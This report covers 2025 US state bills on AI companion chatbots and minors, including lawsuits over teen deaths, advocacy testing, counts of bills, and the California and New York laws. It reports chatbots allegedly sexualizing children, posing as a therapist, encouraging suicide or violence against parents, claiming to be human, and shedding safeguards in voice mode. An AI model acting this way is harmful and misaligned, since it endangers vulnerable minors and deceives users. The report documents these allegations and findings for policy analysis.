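# US state bills on AI companion chatbots and minors in 2025

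## Companion chatbots and the incidents behind the bills

In 2025, US state legislatures began to regulate AI companion chatbots, mainly out of concern for children, and California and New York passed the first laws aimed at these chatbots. Counts of the bills considered that year vary because several organizations track them, each by its own rules. A tracker may include every bill that touches chatbots or only those about companions, and it may count identical text filed under different bill numbers once or several times.

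A companion chatbot is an AI system that keeps up, or can keep up, a human-like personal relationship with a user over many conversations. Character.AI and Replika are two of the best known. On Character.AI, people talk by text or voice with "characters" such as fictional heroes, celebrities or figures invented by other users. *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by the US children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, separates these products from general assistants like ChatGPT because their primary purpose is to meet social needs. The categories can overlap, since teenagers can also confide in ChatGPT, and one of the lawsuits below concerns a boy who did. Lawmakers have defined companion chatbots in at least three ways, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026): by what a system can do, by how it behaves in conversation, or by what its maker designed or marketed it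 for. The first kind of definition can cover general assistants and tutoring tools, while the third could exclude ChatGPT.

A state bill is introduced when a member files it. Committees then hear testimony and may amend the text, and most introduced bills never become law. A bill has passed the legislature once both chambers approve it, though the governor can still veto it. It is enacted when it becomes law, normally by the governor's signature. Some states carry unfinished bills over into the next year's session, so the same bill can be counted in both years. Members also file twin bills, with the same text in both chambers, which gives one proposal two numbers.

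### The incidents

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, that one had posed as a licensed psychotherapist, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult when he wrote about suicide. Character Technologies denied any complicity in the death, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025).

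The complaint quotes romantic and sexual exchanges with characters modeled on *Game of Thrones*, and screenshots show the last one, in which the chatbot urged the boy to "come home," according to the Associated Press (2026). How he understood those words is an inference. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* only that the boy "arguably interpreted" the replies as encouragement. Common Sense Media stated as fact that the companion encouraged him to take his life. Garcia testified that her lawyers had read more messages from his final minutes but that she had not, because the company claims them as trade secrets.

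No court decided whether the allegations were true. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case before evidence is presented. At that stage, a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and decide whether they would support a legal claim. The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The ruling treated the app as a product, which allowed claims under the strict liability that makers bear for defective goods, but only for complaints about its design, namely that it did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting tools, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. Strict product liability did not extend to complaints about the ideas in the conversations. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech gives users a right to receive what the chatbot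 writes. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but declined to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output is speech.

Goldman thought the judge was wrong on both points. In his view, words strung together are speech by definition, and nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what it expresses. He expected the defendants to raise the speech argument again once there was evidence. He also thought Google's position might change, because the judge had relied on alleged internal warnings to infer that Google knew of the danger, and had not yet seen how either company responded to them. Later summaries have oversimplified the ruling. *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review* (Ruckle, 2025), a slide deck by Washington State's chief privacy officer, describes the judge as "rejecting the First Amendment defense," but the judge had left the question open.

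No court has ruled on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings disclosed no terms, and the Associated Press noted that judges still had to approve the agreements. Clare Duffy of CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, counted four cases besides Garcia's. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Law360's entries for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* show that in late February the settlement was still pending and lawyers were disputing fees. By September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI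 chatbot laws around the country* (2026) listed Setzer's family among those who had settled.

Families in Texas sued in December 2024 over two children, both still alive. According to Common Sense Media's summary, a 17-year-old boy who had started using Character.AI at 15 isolated himself, lost weight, and became violent toward his parents after a companion suggested killing them over limits on his screen time. The parents of the other child, an 11-year-old girl, say she was exposed to sexualized conversations from about age nine. These are the parents' accounts, and sources report the worst message differently. Ruckle reports that the chatbot called killing the parents an "understandable response." The January 2026 agreements also covered Texas litigation, again without a trial.

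The earliest of these deaths was that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Her family sued on September 15, 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). Her chats are fairly well documented because law enforcement examined her phone. NPR reports that the logs showed Character.AI bots introducing sexual content she had not invited, and that she at first asked them to stop. The link between the logs and her death rests on the interpretation of her mother, Cynthia Montoya, who believes that shame over those exchanges was behind the troubles Juliana later confided to a different bot. The family settled in January 2026.

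Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, which according to NPR offered to help write his suicide note. His family's suit against OpenAI was still pending in September 2026. In connection with the Senate hearing of September 2025, Ruckle reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Ruckle's slides carry a notice that ChatGPT helped make them, so the hearing record would be a safer source for the number.

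In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversation with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The rules are evidence of what a large company was prepared to allow, which is hard to learn from a chat log, though they do not establish what any particular child saw. A month later Garcia asked Congress to forbid "romantic or sensual" outputs to minors.

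### Cause, and how common the harm is

Chat logs can prove that a chatbot on the market sent a particular message to a child and that no safeguard intervened, which may be reason enough to require one. Proving that the chatbot caused harm also requires showing what would have happened to the same child without it. According to Garcia's complaint, a therapist diagnosed her son with anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder after he began using the app. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media. These facts are consistent with the chatbot making a healthy boy ill, but also with it drawing in a boy who was already becoming ill and then either making him worse or having no effect.

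Lawsuits are also a poor measure of how often such incidents occur. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 13 cases in early 2026, most of them brought by parents of minors. By September, NPR had found at least 75, using broader criteria that included alleged chatbot harms to people of any age. Some of the increase comes from those broader criteria, some may reflect new injuries, and some is probably due to lawyers responding to Garcia's early success, which Goldman had predicted would bring more suits.

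Common Sense Media has looked for evidence beyond individual cases in two ways. The first was a risk assessment, released on April 30, 2025, that it produced with Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school. Testers opened accounts on Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other services, some set up as teenagers as young as 14 and others as adults. They tried to draw out five kinds of harm: harassment and violence, relationship manipulation and control, false information, abuse and hate, and drug use or self-harm.

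Character.AI's text chat refused many sexual prompts from teen accounts, but for some testers the restrictions disappeared in voice mode. Every test account, teen or adult, had several exchanges in which a companion claimed to be real. The companions did better on false information. When asked for ways to persuade someone that vaccines are harmful, they defended vaccines. The overall rating was "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18.

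Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told the Senate on the group's behalf that this was among the most comprehensive independent testing of such products to date. The testers were trying to make the products fail, so their results show what the products will do when pushed, but not how often an ordinary 14-year-old would get the same output. The group also had a position to defend, since it announced its support for bills in California and New York alongside the findings in its press release, *AI Companions Decoded* (2025).

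The second study, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), was a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted it between April 30 and May 14, 2025. NORC drew 719 of the teenagers from a panel it recruits by random sampling and 341 from a commercial panel that people join by choice. It weighted the combined sample to match the US population of that age and put the margin of error at 4.2 percentage points. The cumulative response rate for the random panel was 10.3%.

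The headline finding was that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. The definition that respondents read explains some of this. It named Character.AI and Replika, then added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too, and Robb and Mann concede that some teenagers may have reported ordinary homework help. The figures closer to the legislators' worry are lower:

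| Finding | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Use companions for social interaction or relationships of any kind | 33% | all teenagers |
| Use them for emotional or mental health support | 12% | all teenagers |
| Use them for romantic or flirtatious interaction | 8% | all teenagers |
| Have taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person | 33% | users |
| Have felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% | users |
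| Spend more time with friends than with companions | 80% | users |

A third of users is about a quarter of all teenagers, so taking serious matters to a chatbot is common even on a cautious reading. But the survey measured use and discomfort, not injury, and it didn't follow anyone over time. Its findings can support either side of the argument about the lawsuits. If most teenagers have tried a companion, then some who die by suicide will have used one whether or not it played any part. Robb and Mann argue from the same number that with so many users, even a small rate of harm means a lot of harmed children. Both points are sound, and choosing between them would require knowing the rate of harm, which neither study provides.

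### Which incidents could have prompted the bills

News coverage often presents the 2025 bills as a response to these deaths. Readers can partly test that claim by checking which bills already existed when each incident became public.

The Markup photographed Garcia at the California Capitol on April 8, 2025, speaking in support of SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's bill, which was then before the state Senate and later became law. By early May, the Transparency Coalition's *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids* (2025) had also described bills in New York, Minnesota and North Carolina, and a Utah law on mental health chatbots that the governor had already signed. The proposals differed widely. Minnesota's would have barred minors from all recreational use of companion chatbots, while North Carolina's would have imposed on platforms a "duty of loyalty" to users.

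| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Before the bills of spring 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of Sewell Setzer III | February 2024 | October 2024, by lawsuit | Yes |
| Harm alleged by Texas families | Before December 2024 | December 2024, by lawsuit | Yes |
| Common Sense Media risk assessment | Spring 2025 | April 30, 2025 | No, SB 243 was already pending |
| Common Sense Media survey | April–May 2025 | July 2025 | No |
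| Meta's internal chatbot rules | Before August 2025 | August 2025 | No |
| Death of Adam Raine | 2025 | By September 2025 | No |
| Death of Juliana Peralta | November 2023 | September 2025, by lawsuit | No |

Only the incidents in the first two rows can help explain why anyone filed a bill in early 2025. The evidence for the Setzer case goes beyond timing, since Garcia campaigned for SB 243 in person and the Transparency Coalition opened its account of the bills with her son's story. This shows how supporters argued for a bill, but a sponsor may have had other reasons to draft it. Concern about children and chatbots also predated the lawsuit. According to The Markup, Common Sense Media found Snapchat's chatbot discussing drugs and alcohol with children in 2023. California had also enacted limits on phone notifications to minors in 2024 and considered an age verification bill that failed.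 Even without a death, a companion chatbot bill would have been a natural next step for that legislature, though it might have come later.

The debate in Sacramento was largely about the bill's methods. The bill would have required operators (the companies that make chatbots available to users) to give an AI disclosure, which tells users they are talking to a machine, and to keep a crisis protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and pointing users to help. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they shared the bill's goals but wanted a clearer definition of a companion chatbot. They also opposed the bill's private right of action, which would let harmed individuals sue, not only the state. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected on free speech grounds.

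The later incidents came while some bills were still pending, so they could have affected amendments, votes and signatures. Officials outside the legislatures did react in those weeks. Ruckle lists a letter from 44 attorneys general to 13 AI companies in August 2025 and orders from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requiring seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on minors. The link between the incidents and the bills is even clearer in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the proposals that year repeated complaints from the lawsuits, especially about design that fosters emotional dependence, and Montoya herself approached Colorado lawmakers to work on legislation.

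## How many bills the trackers counted

Published totals for 2025 range from 210 to 1,208 bills, but they cover AI in general, and very few of those bills concern companion chatbots. Trackers and law firms named at least seven companion chatbot bills that year, and the true number was probably no higher than about 20. No tracker appears to have published a total for companion chatbot bills, so any estimate has to rely on partial lists.

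### Counts of all AI bills

MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, updated its count during the year, first in *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), then in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) and *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association, keeps a list that other organizations often cite, including the data company LexisNexis in *State legislatures continue to tackle AI use in healthcare*. The Transparency Coalition (2025), a Seattle nonprofit that supports AI legislation, announced its total in a press release. The University of Denver's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* is a research project. The narrowest count is in *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

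| Tracker | AI bills in 2025 | Date of count | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,080 | Late summer 2025 | Anything related to AI |
| MultiState | 1,136 | November 21, 2025 | Same |
| MultiState | 1,208 | End of 2025 | Same |
| NCSL, cited by Gluck and colleagues | 1,033 | By October 2025 | Anything related to AI |
| NCSL, cited by LexisNexis | More than 1,140 | Later total | Same |
| University of Denver | 657 | Full year | Bills mainly about AI |
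| Transparency Coalition | Nearly 600, in 45 states | October 30, 2025 | "AI-related", no rule given |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210, in 42 states | October 2025 | Bills likely to affect private companies |

MultiState's total is so high partly because it combines the bills it tracks for clients with different interests. Besides bills on generative AI, the total includes bills on study committees, education budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition. MultiState also counts New York's twin bills separately in its total of introductions, though it merges them in its count of laws.

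NCSL's list is broad too. Samantha Lattof, a policy fellow on the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan staff, reviewed the list's health bills for the memo *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)*. Lattof (2026) found that the list could include spending bills that mention AI only once as well as bills wholly about AI. NCSL also seemed to assign categories based on bills' names and summaries, so a search by category can miss subjects mentioned only in the full text.

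NCSL's figures differ depending on which organization reports them. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025. A chart by Gluck and colleagues puts "private sector use" at 10.5% of NCSL's 1,033 bills, or about 108. NCSL can place one bill in several categories, which may explain some of the gap. Gluck and colleagues also divided NCSL's bills by whether they put obligations on industry, but the two groups add up to 980 rather than 1,033.

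The Denver project separates "core" bills, where AI is the main subject, from "adjacent" ones, where AI is a tool within some other policy. Its count of 657 core bills is close to the Transparency Coalition's figure. The Coalition may have made a similar distinction, but it doesn't explain its method in its press release.

FPF looked for bills that would matter to companies that build or use AI. It left out bills that only mention AI in passing, bills that update criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, public education or workforce investment. It kept bills on government use of AI if they were likely to affect the government's suppliers. Even so, about a quarter of its 210 bills put no direct obligation on industry.

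Several organizations counted health care bills in the same year, and their totals show how much these choices matter. MultiState had counted 83 by late summer. LexisNexis credits NCSL with 130. Lattof got 168 from NCSL's lists by adding any bill with "health" in its title or summary. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2025), from a law and consulting firm, listed more than 250 by June 30. The highest count is three times the lowest and is also the earliest, so differences in counting date can't explain the gap.

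### Counts of chatbot bills

FPF's pie chart of its 2025 bills gives chatbots a 3.8% share but no bill count. The count is probably nine, or possibly eight. Eight bills would be 3.8% of 210, but the chart's base must be larger than 210, because its smallest slice, finance, is 0.4%, and one bill out of 210 would round to 0.5%. FPF gives some bills more than one label (Utah's HB 452 appears under health, chatbots and legal defenses), and a base of 239 labels reproduces every percentage in the chart. Nine labels out of 239 is 3.8%. Both the base and the chatbot count are inferred from rounded percentages, since FPF published neither.

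Nine is too low for a count of all chatbot bills. Gluck and colleagues name seven that had passed at least one chamber, so a total of nine would mean that all but two got that far, an extraordinary success rate for legislation. FPF probably sorted other chatbot bills into different categories. By the definitions in its supplement, a bill requiring an AI disclosure could fall under "transparency" or "generative AI", and one on mental health chatbots under "health".

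Manatt Health found that legislatures had passed five chatbot bills by June 30, 2025, and that a dozen others had not passed, for a total of about 17. Most of the dozen were general disclosure bills. Two of the five apply to more than chatbots. Illinois's HB 1806 restricts the use of AI in therapy, and Utah's SB 226 covers disclosure of generative AI by certain professions.

Several sources give bill numbers that can be used to check these totals. In spring 2025, *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids* described bills in five states. Earlier that year, Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, listed chatbot bills in five states, of which only New York was also on the Coalition's list. The remaining bill numbers are in FPF's report and MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026).

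| State | Bill | Main subject | About companion chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243 | AI disclosure and crisis protocols | Yes |
| California | AB 1064 | Children's access to companion chatbots | Yes |
| California | SB 300 | Companion chatbots | Yes |
| California | AB 410 | AI disclosure by bots | No |
| Hawaii | HB 639 / SB 640 | AI disclosure or liability for deception | No |
| Idaho | HB 127 | AI disclosure or liability for deception | No |
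| Illinois | HB 3021 | AI disclosure or liability for deception | No |
| Maine | LD 1727 | AI disclosure in commerce | No |
| Massachusetts | SD 2223 | AI disclosure or liability for deception | No |
| Minnesota | SF 1857 | Ban on recreational use by minors | Yes |
| New Hampshire | HB 143 | Liability for steering children toward sex, drugs, self-harm or violence | No |
| New York | S 3008 / A 3008 | AI disclosure and crisis protocols, within the state budget | Yes |
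| New York | S 5668 / A 6767 | Liability for chatbot harms, parental consent | Yes |
| New York | A 222 | AI disclosure or liability for deception | No |
| North Carolina | SB 624 | Duty of loyalty to users | Yes |
| Utah | HB 452 | Mental health chatbots | No |

The list contains 16 proposals in 11 states, and seven of the proposals are about companion chatbots. It is a minimum, because none of these sources was meant to be complete. It also confirms that FPF's category was narrow. Nine of the 16 are not among the seven that FPF reported as having passed a chamber, and its chart could include at most two of those nine.

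The seven companion chatbot bills differ greatly in what they would have done. Minnesota's, by Senator Erin Maye Quade, would have made users prove their age before they could use a chatbot, with penalties of up to $5 million. North Carolina's, by Senator Jim Burgin, set no age limit but would have imposed a duty of loyalty requiring platforms to act in users' best interests, which included preventing emotional dependence, limiting data collection and telling users that the chatbot is a machine without emotions. New York's S 5668, which fell between the two, would have required a parent's consent for minors and made platforms lock out for three days any minor who mentioned suicide or self-harm. Trackers count each of these as one bill, the same as a bill that requires only an on-screen notice.

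The organizations best placed to count companion chatbot bills gave no total in their summaries. MultiState gave separate figures for deepfakes (301 bills), health care and government use, but none for chatbots. The Transparency Coalition called chatbots a major theme of the year but did not say how many bills there were. The consumer group Public Citizen's tracker on children and chatbots lists states rather than bills, according to Lassen News' *Public Citizen unveils new tracker for state legislation regulating chatbots*.

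A reasonable range for the number of companion chatbot bills in 2025 is therefore seven to about 20. The lower end is solid, except that North Carolina's bill may not have been limited to companion chatbots. The upper end is a judgment based on Manatt Health's count of 17 bills, which covered chatbots of every kind. Most of those that failed were general disclosure bills, so the number of companion chatbot bills should be well under 17, even allowing for later filings and some missed bills. The upper end is too low if Manatt Health missed a great many bills, and the health care counts show that trackers can differ that much.

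### Twin bills and carried-over bills

The 16 proposals above have 19 bill numbers because three of them were each introduced as two matching bills. A tracker that counts every bill number would report a total 19% higher for the same proposals.

For *Governing AI in Mental Health*, Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues recorded how many bills they dropped at each stage of their review. On May 19, 2025, they searched LegiScan, a website that covers all 50 state legislatures, for bills introduced since January 2022. A bill had to contain an AI term, such as "chatbot" or "machine learning", and a health term, such as "mental", "behavioral" or "healthcare". One of four reviewers screened each result, and the lead author then checked them all.

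| Counting rule | Bills |
|---|---|
| Every search result | 793 |
| Without 523 irrelevant bills | 270 |
| Without 124 twins and superseded versions | 146 |
| Without 3 more found irrelevant on a closer reading | 143 |
| Only those that explicitly mention mental health uses | 28 |

Counts of state bills on AI and mental health could vary widely depending on whether they include unrelated search results and repeated bills. Two thirds of the search results were unrelated to the subject. Of the 270 related bills, 46% were duplicates or earlier versions of another bill on the list.

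Subtracting 46% from MultiState's 1,208 would be a mistake because Shumate and colleagues looked at more than three years of bills, so the same proposal could return in a new session, and they did not report twin bills and older versions separately. Their count of 143 covers a longer period and a different subject, including hospital software and insurance, so it is not a rival count of companion chatbot bills. They found no qualifying bill in 12 states, including Idaho, although Inside Privacy had listed an Idaho chatbot bill in 2025.

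Carried-over bills also make it unclear which year a bill belongs to. Most states run a two-year session covering 2025 and 2026. California's AB 410 passed one chamber in 2025, and MultiState still described it as a proposal in January 2026. A tracker that counts live bills would include it in both years, while one that counts new filings would include it only in 2025. New Jersey and Virginia run sessions covering 2024 and 2025, so MultiState's list of 2025 laws includes two Virginia bills that the governor signed in 2024.

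### Was the surge in 2025 or 2026?

The counts for 2026 are far higher. By mid-January, MultiState had found companion chatbot bills in 15 states. In February the Transparency Coalition counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states, a figure that the law firm Baker Botts repeated in *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). A little later the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 in 34 states, about half of them on companion chatbots. The forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) later put the number introduced at "nearly 100". The tracker lists only bills that have passed a chamber, so its weekly updates don't provide a newer total.

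The nine chatbot bills in FPF's 2025 chart and its later count of 98 measure different things, so they don't show that chatbot bills multiplied elevenfold. The nine are bills that FPF labeled as chatbot bills within a list of industry-facing AI legislation, and at least seven known chatbot bills fell outside that label. The 98 come from a project set up to find chatbot bills. FPF did not say whether they include bills carried over from 2025, or whether it counted twin bills as one. The periods also differ. The 2025 report covers most of a year, while the 98 accumulated within a few months, which if anything makes the ratio too low.

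Dividing 98 by Manatt Health's 17 gives a little under sixfold, but this comparison also has problems because the two organizations used different rules. For companion chatbots alone, half of 98 is 49, which is seven times the seven named bills. But seven is a minimum, and any missing bills would lower the multiple. If there were 20 bills in 2025, 49 would be about two and a half times as many.

The number of chatbot bills almost certainly rose sharply between 2025 and early 2026, though the size of the increase is unknown. If chatbot bills of all kinds had been as common in 2025 as in early 2026, the sources behind the named list would have to have missed more than 80 of them. Pluribus News' *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* also described a "dramatic uptick" from a year earlier, when such bills were only starting to appear. A later article, *Explosion of companion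 chatbot bills signals legislator alarm* (2026), called chatbots the top category of state AI legislation for 2026 and found bills to restrict minors' access in at least 29 states.

"Surge" fairly describes AI bills in general in 2025. MultiState's total rose 91%, from 634 in 2024 to 1,208, and the University of Denver's count of core bills nearly doubled from its previous peak. For chatbot bills, the word better describes 2026, and the Transparency Coalition applied it to that year in the headline on its count of 78 bills. In 2025, MultiState counted 301 deepfake bills, compared with the 16 chatbot proposals named above. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) predicted "the year of the chatbot bill" in mid-February 2026, when chatbot bills passed the Virginia and Washington Senates within a week.

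## What the California and New York laws require

Two of the seven companion chatbot bills named above became law in 2025. New York acted first, adding Article 47 to the General Business Law through the state budget bill, S 3008 / A 3008. California's SB 243 followed in October. Both laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a crisis protocol, but only California's has rules specifically for children.

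### California's SB 243

Senator Steve Padilla's bill passed the Assembly 59–1 and the Senate 33–3 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The system must have a natural language interface, give adaptive, human-like responses, and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by showing human traits and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Three kinds of product fall outside the definition:

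- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity or technical assistance
- video game bots that can discuss only the game, and not mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response

Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They do not have to give adults this notice if nobody could mistake the app for a person. Every operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

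The crisis protocol applies to users of all ages. An operator may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

The operator has three more duties when it knows that a user is a minor. It must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, even if no one would be misled. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. That wording leaves a gap for written role-play in which a character describes sex with the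 user, since the role-play contains no image and may never directly tell the minor to do anything. Several of the lawsuits complain about such exchanges.

Starting July 1, 2027, operators must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on the protocols they use and the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The reports can't include personal information, and the office will post the data. Operators must measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods," but the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify, as the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out. Without a common method, the numbers will be hard to compare, because a company with many referrals might have more users in crisis or just a more sensitive detector.

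Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law sets no civil penalties for a public agency to collect, so enforcement under the law itself depends on these lawsuits.

### What the California legislature removed

An earlier version of SB 243 would have barred unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025). Slot machines use the same kind of reward to keep people playing. The ban was the bill's most direct attempt to regulate habit-forming design, and the final text has no similar provision. Earlier drafts also called for independent audits and for reports on how often chatbots themselves raised the subject of suicide. The enacted version omits the audits and requires a count only of referrals.

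Common Sense Media, which had endorsed the bill in April 2025, withdrew its support after the late amendments and backed AB 1064, the stricter bill then before the same legislature. The amended bill still included the private right of action that TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed, with its $1,000 minimum.

### New York's Article 47

New York lawmakers passed their budget on May 8, 2025 (WSKG, 2025). Article 47 took effect on November 5.

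The law calls these products "AI companions." Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things:

- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged
- asking emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt
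- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about personal matters

The law joins the three with "and", so a system that does only two is not an AI companion. The law also excludes customer service systems, internal business tools, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

For adults, New York's notice rule is stricter than California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the beginning of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists this under the heading "interrupt extended use," but the rule requires only a notice, and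 the user can keep talking.

New York's crisis protocol, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what the user writes and must refer the user to a crisis service. California's protocol instead focuses on the chatbot's output.

Article 47 authorizes only the attorney general to enforce it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025) allows injunctions and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and the penalties go to a state suicide prevention fund. A year-long violation could cost an operator about $5.5 million.

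| | California SB 243 | New York Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | What the chatbot is capable of | What its design simulates, by three listed behaviors |
| AI disclosure to adults | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always, and again every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Yes | Yes |
| Extra duties toward minors | Yes, if the operator knows the user's age | None |
| Public reporting | Yearly from July 2027 | None |
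| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day |

Article 47 contains no duty specific to minors. Its five sections cover definitions, the crisis protocol, notices, enforcement and severability, and none mentions age. The law protects children only as it protects other users, although Hochul defended it largely by pointing to the young. WSHU (2025) quoted her warning that young people who turn to AI for friendship risk "poor social development and dire outcomes." The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes SB 243, not the earlier New York law, as the first with protections tailored to minors.

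A separate New York bill, S 5668, did address minors. It contained the parental consent rule and three-day lockout described earlier, and would have made companies liable for certain harms. Under Article 47, by contrast, a teenager who mentions suicide sees a hotline number and can keep chatting. A lockout would end a conversation that might be making things worse, but it would cut off a lonely child at a bad moment and could teach teenagers not to mention suicide. The legislature left these provisions out of the 2025 budget.

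### One teenager under both definitions

Suppose a 15-year-old talks every day to a general assistant such as ChatGPT about feeling lonely and anxious. The assistant remembers earlier conversations, and its maker sells it as a tool for work and study.

Under California's law, the assistant is probably a companion chatbot. It converses in a human-like way, its memory lets it sustain a relationship, and the teenager's daily visits are good evidence that it can meet social needs. The exclusion for productivity tools doesn't help the maker, because it covers only bots used solely for productivity. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, also concludes that the definition likely covers some general-purpose chatbots. The maker could still argue that the assistant can't meet "social needs," which the law doesn't define, particularly if it had trained the assistant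 to steer conversations about those needs toward friends and family.

Even if SB 243 covers the assistant, the extra duties toward minors depend on what the operator knows. The duties clearly apply if the teenager gave a true birth date. If the account says 21, the family would have to show that the operator knew the user was a minor, perhaps from messages about tenth-grade homework. SB 243 does not define knowledge or require anyone to check ages. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes every evening may never see the break reminder, because it appears only after three hours.

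New York's definition is harder to satisfy. The assistant's memory and personal dialogue fit two of the three behaviors, but it must also ask emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to a prompt. Asking at the start of a session whether the teenager is feeling better than yesterday meets that test, but lawyers could argue either way if the assistant only ends its replies with "How did that make you feel?" The maker could also argue that it did not design the assistant to simulate a relationship, or that it primarily designed and marketed it for efficiency or research. Coverage is therefore arguable in New York, even though the teenager uses the assistant exactly as others use Replika. If Article 47 does apply, the maker must provide the daily notice and crisis protocol regardless of the teenager's age.

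### AB 1064 and the veto

California's legislature also sent Newsom a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It passed on September 11, 2025, the same day as Padilla's SB 243, according to Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025). AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, including encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions. The harmful conduct also included prioritizing validation of the child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, and pursuing engagement at the expense of safety features.

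Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, he supported the bill's goal but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally keep minors from using the products at all. He argued that young people needed to learn to use AI safely, and he offered to work on a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

Supporters replied that the bill would have banned only unsafe chatbots, leaving companies free to offer safe ones to children. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on pressure from the technology industry. It then proposed a ballot measure with similar restrictions, and in January 2026 joined OpenAI in backing a compromise version.

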